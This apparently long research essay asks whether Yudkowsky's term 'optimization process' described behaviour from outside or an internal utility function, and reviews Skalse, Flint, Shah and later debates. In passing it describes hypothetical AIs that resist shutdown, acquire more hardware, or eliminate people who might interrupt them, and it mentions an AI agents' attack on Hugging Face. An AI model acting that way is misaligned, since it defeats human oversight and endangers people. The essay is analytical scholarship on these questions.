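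This method supports asking whether Yudkowsky meant an outside description, but not answering from his choice of words. He had already distinguished outside descriptions from inner parts in 2001 and 2003, so it's fairer to ask which he meant than to ask what Marsilius thought about the separation of powers. In one case he told readers what he was doing, in a 2004 "misleading terminology alert" about the words "artificial intelligence". He could give that warning without a theory of what the machine contains.

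The method also makes it harder to reconcile his remarks. In 2007 he said that evolution has a utility function, and in 2008 that it doesn't have a consistent one. He was probably using the term in two senses. But he was posting almost every day, and Skinner would remind us that he may simply have contradicted himself.

According to Asard, Skinner thought that an audience can recognize an intention only if it falls within the conventions they share. The readers of Overcoming Bias had no settled convention for "optimization process". Roko took it to mean a Bayesian utility maximizer, while Shane took it to be broader than "mind". But unlike Marsilius, Yudkowsky could answer readers' questions, and his replies are some of the best evidence we have of what he meant.

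*The Mythologies of Contextualism* calls Skinner's approach an unsuccessful attempt to make the interpretation of texts truly methodical. Applying it here still requires judgment about whether the context of a 2004 message is the thread it answers or everything Yudkowsky had written about goal systems since 1999. The second choice makes it look more likely that the message refers to an internal component.

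### Other reasons for the same words

The wish to avoid assuming that a machine is like a human explains much of the vocabulary. We would expect writers with this aim to use impersonal language even for a machine whose utility function they had just specified, as Hay did when he wrote that his device "doesn't think at all".

Early writers also needed a term for machines that nobody knew how to build, one broad enough to cover neural networks, theorem provers and designs no one had thought of yet. "Predator" is similarly broad, and a biologist can apply it to both spiders and sharks without denying that their anatomy differs. Bostrom used "optimization process" in this way in 2012, for a system too alien to have recognizable beliefs and desires.

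Another reason was measurement. In the September 2008 post on LessWrong, Yudkowsky recalled a senior AI researcher who had suggested measuring an AI's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people count lines of code as "lines produced" when they should count them as "lines spent". Yudkowsky proposed measuring the result first and then dividing by the resources used. If two programs both achieve 20 bits, but one takes ten hours and the other takes one, they score 2 and 20 bits per hour. He called intelligence "efficient optimization", so he needed a separate word for what a system achieves, regardless of how efficiently or by what mechanism.

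Another LessWrong member praised the term because it avoids arguments about whether a machine is truly intelligent. He wrote that people once treated chess as a test of intelligence, but that they stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a computer does it better than they can. In his view, the important question for the Singularity Institute's work was whether computers could optimize the world.

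A writer could have chosen "optimization process" for any of these reasons, and all of them are compatible with a utility function inside the machine. Yudkowsky himself stated the reasons about human-like assumptions and measurement.

### How far the wording moves the odds

Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence is. Suppose we start with even odds between the external reading and the internal one. On the external reading, the chance that Yudkowsky would write as he did is 0.9. On the internal reading it is 0.7, because he had other reasons to choose those words. Then:

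odds after = odds before × 0.9 / 0.7 = 1 × 1.29 ≈ 1.29

These odds correspond to a probability of about 56% for the external reading, up from 50%.

Ten uses of "optimization process" by one writer are only slightly stronger evidence than one. Ten independent pieces of evidence of this strength would raise the odds to about 12 to 1, or 92%, but these uses aren't independent. A writer who has settled on a term keeps using it, so the second use was nearly certain after the first.

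A single passage of another kind can outweigh them. Suppose the chance that Yudkowsky would describe an optimizer as having "the utility function over the outcomes" in the middle is 0.1 on the external reading and 0.4 on the internal one. The odds of the external reading then fall to 1.29 × 0.1 / 0.4 ≈ 0.32, or a probability of about 24%. Someone who thinks he was only giving an example might choose 0.3 and 0.4 instead, which gives about 49%.

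The calculation is also valid only if he applied the same reading to everything. He may have held the external reading for people and the internal one for machines, in which case evidence about people shouldn't change our view of what he meant about machines. The last column of the table below therefore matters more than the number of passages on each side.

| Date | Passage | Reading it supports | Does a rival reading predict it equally well? |
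|---|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* defines goals as mental imagery | Internal component | No, but Yudkowsky later disowned most of the study |
| January 2004 | Yudkowsky calls intelligence "a vastly faster optimization process" | External description, weakly | Yes |
| February 2004 | He separates an AI's "utility computation" from its model of the world | Internal component | No |
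| May 2004 | He prefers "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" to "Artificial Intelligence" | External description, weakly | Yes, as a warning about human-like assumptions |
| June 2004 | He writes that "wanting is deduced from deciding" | External description | No, but he is discussing humans |
| November 2007 | He refers to natural selection's "known utility function" | External description | No, but he is discussing evolution |
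| March 2008 | Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will make their goals explicit | Design ideal, then internal component | No |
| June 2008 | Yudkowsky denies that evolution and humans have consistent utility functions | External description or design ideal | Yes, each predicts it about as well as the other |
| September 2008 | He infers a process's preferences from what makes a message shorter | External description | Partly, since a measure of results can ignore mechanisms |
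| September 2008 | He puts a utility function in the middle of an imagined optimizer | Internal component | No, though it is one possible design |
| January 2011 | A LessWrong commenter allows a utility function to be implicit in "structure or behaviour" | External description | Partly, since "structure" could mean something inside |

The strongest evidence for the external reading is about humans and evolution, while the strongest evidence for an internal component is about machines someone might design. The main exception is the message-length test, which Yudkowsky also applied to Deep Blue.

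### One word for two kinds of thing

The word "optimizer" is also ambiguous. Joar Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, pointed out that people use it both for a system that solves an optimization problem by computation and for one that pushes its surroundings in some direction.

A bakery might use a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, to decide how many loaves and cakes to make from 50 kilos of flour. The computer finds the most profitable mix and prints it, but it doesn't do anything to the bakery. By contrast, a simple learning system might keep a table of how well each action has worked in each situation, then take the action with the best entry. It will push its surroundings towards whatever earns rewards, although Skalse says it runs no optimization algorithm inside. (One could object that finding the best entry in a table is a very small optimization problem.)

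Skalse thought that some arguments about AI risk confuse optimizing a computation with acting on the world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined software that searches so cleverly for a solution that it plans to acquire more computers and eliminate people who might interrupt it. Skalse accepted that powerful software might optimize its own calculations, but saw no explanation of why it would start acting on the world. He suspected the same confusion in Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Dreams of Friendliness*, or at least found it unclear which kind of optimization Yudkowsky meant.

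One commenter replied that every computation is a physical process, so a program that solves equations is always acting on its environment. Skalse had already compared a computer that solves linear programs very quickly with one that solves them more slowly and tries to stop people from switching it off. The faster machine is the better solver, but only the slower one is trying to control its surroundings. Other commenters worried that a solver could become something like the slower machine, for example if it found that buying more hardware would give it the answer sooner.

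By 2019 some researchers had given "optimizer" a strictly internal definition. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when a trained model "is itself an optimizer". They defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hay's stamp device fits this definition, but the version that looks up its packets in a list doesn't. Someone who learned the word from this paper and then read the 2008 posts would read an internal objective into every use of it, a mistake like the one about Marsilius.

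Yudkowsky's September 2008 post mixes computation and action. He described planning as finding a tiny target in "a huge search space", such as the winning moves among all the legal moves in chess. But he also predicted that a powerful intelligence would "steer reality into regions" that it prefers. Evolution searches through designs by building them and letting most of them die, while an AI with a model of the world could search before acting. "Optimization process" can cover both because it refers to the improbable result, so calling something an optimization process doesn't establish whether it has a utility function inside.

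#### A quarrel over effects and internal operations

LessWrong members argued about this before the Singularity Institute changed its name. One commenter complained that "optimization process" suggests a strong effect on the environment, and so makes an AI sound dangerous before anyone has shown that it is. He thought people were confusing two kinds of machine. A program that improves the design of an aircraft wing may run a simulator a huge number of times without touching a real wing. A machine that set out to improve real wings would need a model of the world and a goal that somehow referred to things outside the machine.

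He also imagined two agents with the same goals, including leaving the world much as it would have been without them. The faster agent can consider more plans, so it finds ways to achieve its other goals with less disturbance. It's more intelligent, but it appears to optimize its surroundings less.

This is a good objection to what the term suggests, but not to Yudkowsky's definition. His measure ranks outcomes by the agent's preferences, so an agent that prefers a world with very little disturbance could score high by bringing one about, if few possible outcomes have so little.

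The critic's opponent preferred "optimizer" because it covers things that are not artificial and may not be intelligent, and asked which observable properties of a system would be evidence of intelligence. The critic wanted to discuss how people would actually build such machines. A third participant thought that people using the new name were assuming what they needed to prove, and compared this to calling the Moon a "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball" and then asking what it was made of. Another answered that "artificial intelligence" leads people to assume more, since they expect intelligence to be humanlike.

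These readers disagreed about whether the term was useful, but they mostly took it to describe effects. The critic complained that the term distracted people from what goes on inside, but did not claim that it described the inside falsely.

#### Whole systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint avoided the question of which part is the optimizer by considering whole systems. A building site with its workers meets his definition of an optimizing system, because if someone removes a wall at night, the workers will put it back in the morning. A satellite doesn't, because a push leaves it in a different orbit.

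Flint also considered a bottle cap, a case that Daniel Filan had raised against definitions based on improbable results. The cap keeps water in a small region of space, so it might score highly under such a definition. But if a drop gets out, nothing brings it back, so the bottle and cap are not an optimizing system. Filan's other case was the liver. A person needs a working liver to earn money, but it would be odd to say the liver is optimizing for wealth. Flint answered that the person and the economy form an optimizing system, and that there may be no fact about which part of it does the optimizing.

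His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1, calculates the slope of the function (*x*² − 2)² at that point, moves the guess slightly downhill and repeats. Eventually the guess reaches 1.41421. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still comes back to 1.41421. (If they change it to −3, it goes to −1.41421 instead, so the range of starting points isn't quite as wide as Flint claims.)

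The program also shows that, even with all the code in front of us, it isn't always obvious whether a function counts as an internal component. One line of Flint's code calculates (*x*² − 2)² on every round, but the program never uses the answer. It uses only the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), which is calculated on a separate line. If a programmer changes the 2 inside the brackets to a 3 in the first line, the program still finds the square root of 2. If the programmer makes the same change in the slope line, it finds the square root of 3. So the function that the program minimizes is written in the code, but the program finds the minimum using only a formula derived from that function.

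Flint used two scales that help with such cases. Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a new target. A robot that moves a vase scores high on both, since a change to a few memory cells could send the vase somewhere else. A tree has no separate part that controls its growth, and changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

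The internal reading fits systems like the robot best. Natural selection is more like the tree, since reversing its preference for dark moths would require changing the bark or the birds. Yudkowsky called both kinds of system "optimization processes", so we can't infer much from his use of the term for evolution about where he expected an AI to fall on these scales.

### What the writers said later

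Later statements can help, but a writer's account of what they meant in 2004 is different from a statement of what they believe now, and that account can be wrong.

For example, LessWrong's wiki reports that Yudkowsky has since said the original lesson of the paperclip maximizer was about an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, but which ended up with an arbitrary one of its own. If that recollection is right, the goal was meant as something internal to the AI. This fits his 2004 example of the AI trained on smiles. It fits less well with his February 2004 exchange with Henson, where he advised anyone who wants something other than paperclips not to build "a paperclip optimization process", as if the builders would choose the target. He may have merged two examples in memory or been thinking of a different early discussion.

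Most of the later evidence is about later views. In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky wrote an article called *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* for the explanatory website Arbital. Its main claim is that strongly optimized agents will look to humans as if they follow the rules of probability and expected utility, at least approximately. This is close to the external reading, and he was applying it to AI. In late 2023 Nate Soares, by then president of MIRI, published a post with an even clearer title, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. By "wanting" he meant roughly that a system keeps turning back towards some target whatever obstacles it meets. But Soares joined the institute in 2014, so his post isn't first-hand evidence of what its writers meant ten years earlier.

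*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) divides the work of intelligence into predicting and steering. For example, a driver predicts that a road will be blocked and steers round it to reach the station. Like "optimization process", "steering" describes what a system brings about, and people can apply it to a neural network without finding any stored goal. Yudkowsky had already written about steering reality in 2008, but he also described an optimizer then into which someone could install the right utility function.

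The later language is weak evidence of what he meant in 2008, because changes in AI might have made the outside language more attractive. In 2008 he could imagine programmers writing an AI's goals into it. By 2025 companies were training large networks whose goals nobody could work out from the numbers inside. A writer would then want to talk about behaviour, whatever he had believed in 2008.

Close readers weren't sure what Yudkowsky had meant either. In a 2021 dialogue with him, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed to discuss "what you mean by utility functions" and the intuitions behind them. Ngo had studied Yudkowsky's early writings and already had criticisms of them, so the vocabulary alone probably hadn't made the meaning clear.

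### What critics say the early texts assumed

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) criticized an inference that he thought many people in AI safety were making. Coherence arguments hold that an agent which departs from expected utility theory must be following a strategy that some other strategy beats. People concluded from these arguments that advanced AIs would maximize expected utility, and then that they would pursue goals in a dangerous way. Shah made the same point that Roko had made about the rock, that every behaviour fits some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which nobody would say has goals in the ordinary sense.

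If the early writers had meant utility only as an outside description, with no limit on what the function could reward, Shah's point would defeat their warnings, because "it will maximize some utility function" would predict nothing. They plainly thought they were predicting something, which is a reason to doubt this unrestricted version of the external reading. But Shah was criticizing a talk and an article from several years after 2012, and what people believed in 2018.

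Several replies accepted Shah's mathematics. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. A reviewer of Shah's post doubted that Shah had identified the claim Yudkowsky intended. The reviewer took Yudkowsky to mean that if an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right mathematical model for it. That claim leaves open whether the agent has a utility function inside. A commenter on *Another argument against maximizer centric alignment* distinguished the claim that expected utility approximately describes powerful agents from the claim that an AI will have an explicit utility function as soon as someone turns it on.

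Yudkowsky replied to Shah in 2026 and complained that the objection missed how "the actual argument" works. An AI that pays to trade fruit in a circle loses money for nothing, like Omohundro's traveller. Training that grades an AI by later outcomes will penalize this kind of circular trading, as natural selection does in animals. This is why animals mostly "behave like they have ranked desires". He cited the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as evidence that training produces agents coherent enough to carry out such a plan.

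Omohundro's reply supports the external reading of his present view, since it's about how agents come to behave. It's less useful as evidence about the early texts, because his 2008 argument relied mainly on an AI repairing its own inconsistencies, while the 2026 version relies mainly on training. Both versions reach the same conclusion about coherent behaviour, so the change is easy to miss.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) concluded that Yudkowsky claims a superintelligence will behave like a utility maximizer because he expects it to care only about future outcomes, and not, for example, about keeping a promise for its own sake. A commenter on the post objected, as Skinner would have, that Yudkowsky "never actually says" this in the texts Byrnes linked to, and that Byrnes was guessing at what lay behind Yudkowsky's conclusions.

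In the argument that followed Yudkowsky's 2026 reply, another participant repeated the charge. He thought Yudkowsky's past writings had tended to assume, without arguing for it, that outcomes are what matter to an AI. The 2007 sketch of a decision system does attach utilities only to outcomes, so the charge is fair for that text. But Yudkowsky presented the sketch as an ideal. In 2008 he also told Roko that preserving people's self-determination was hard to interpret as maximizing expected utility, so he had at least noticed that some of what he wanted from a Friendly AI didn't fit the formula.
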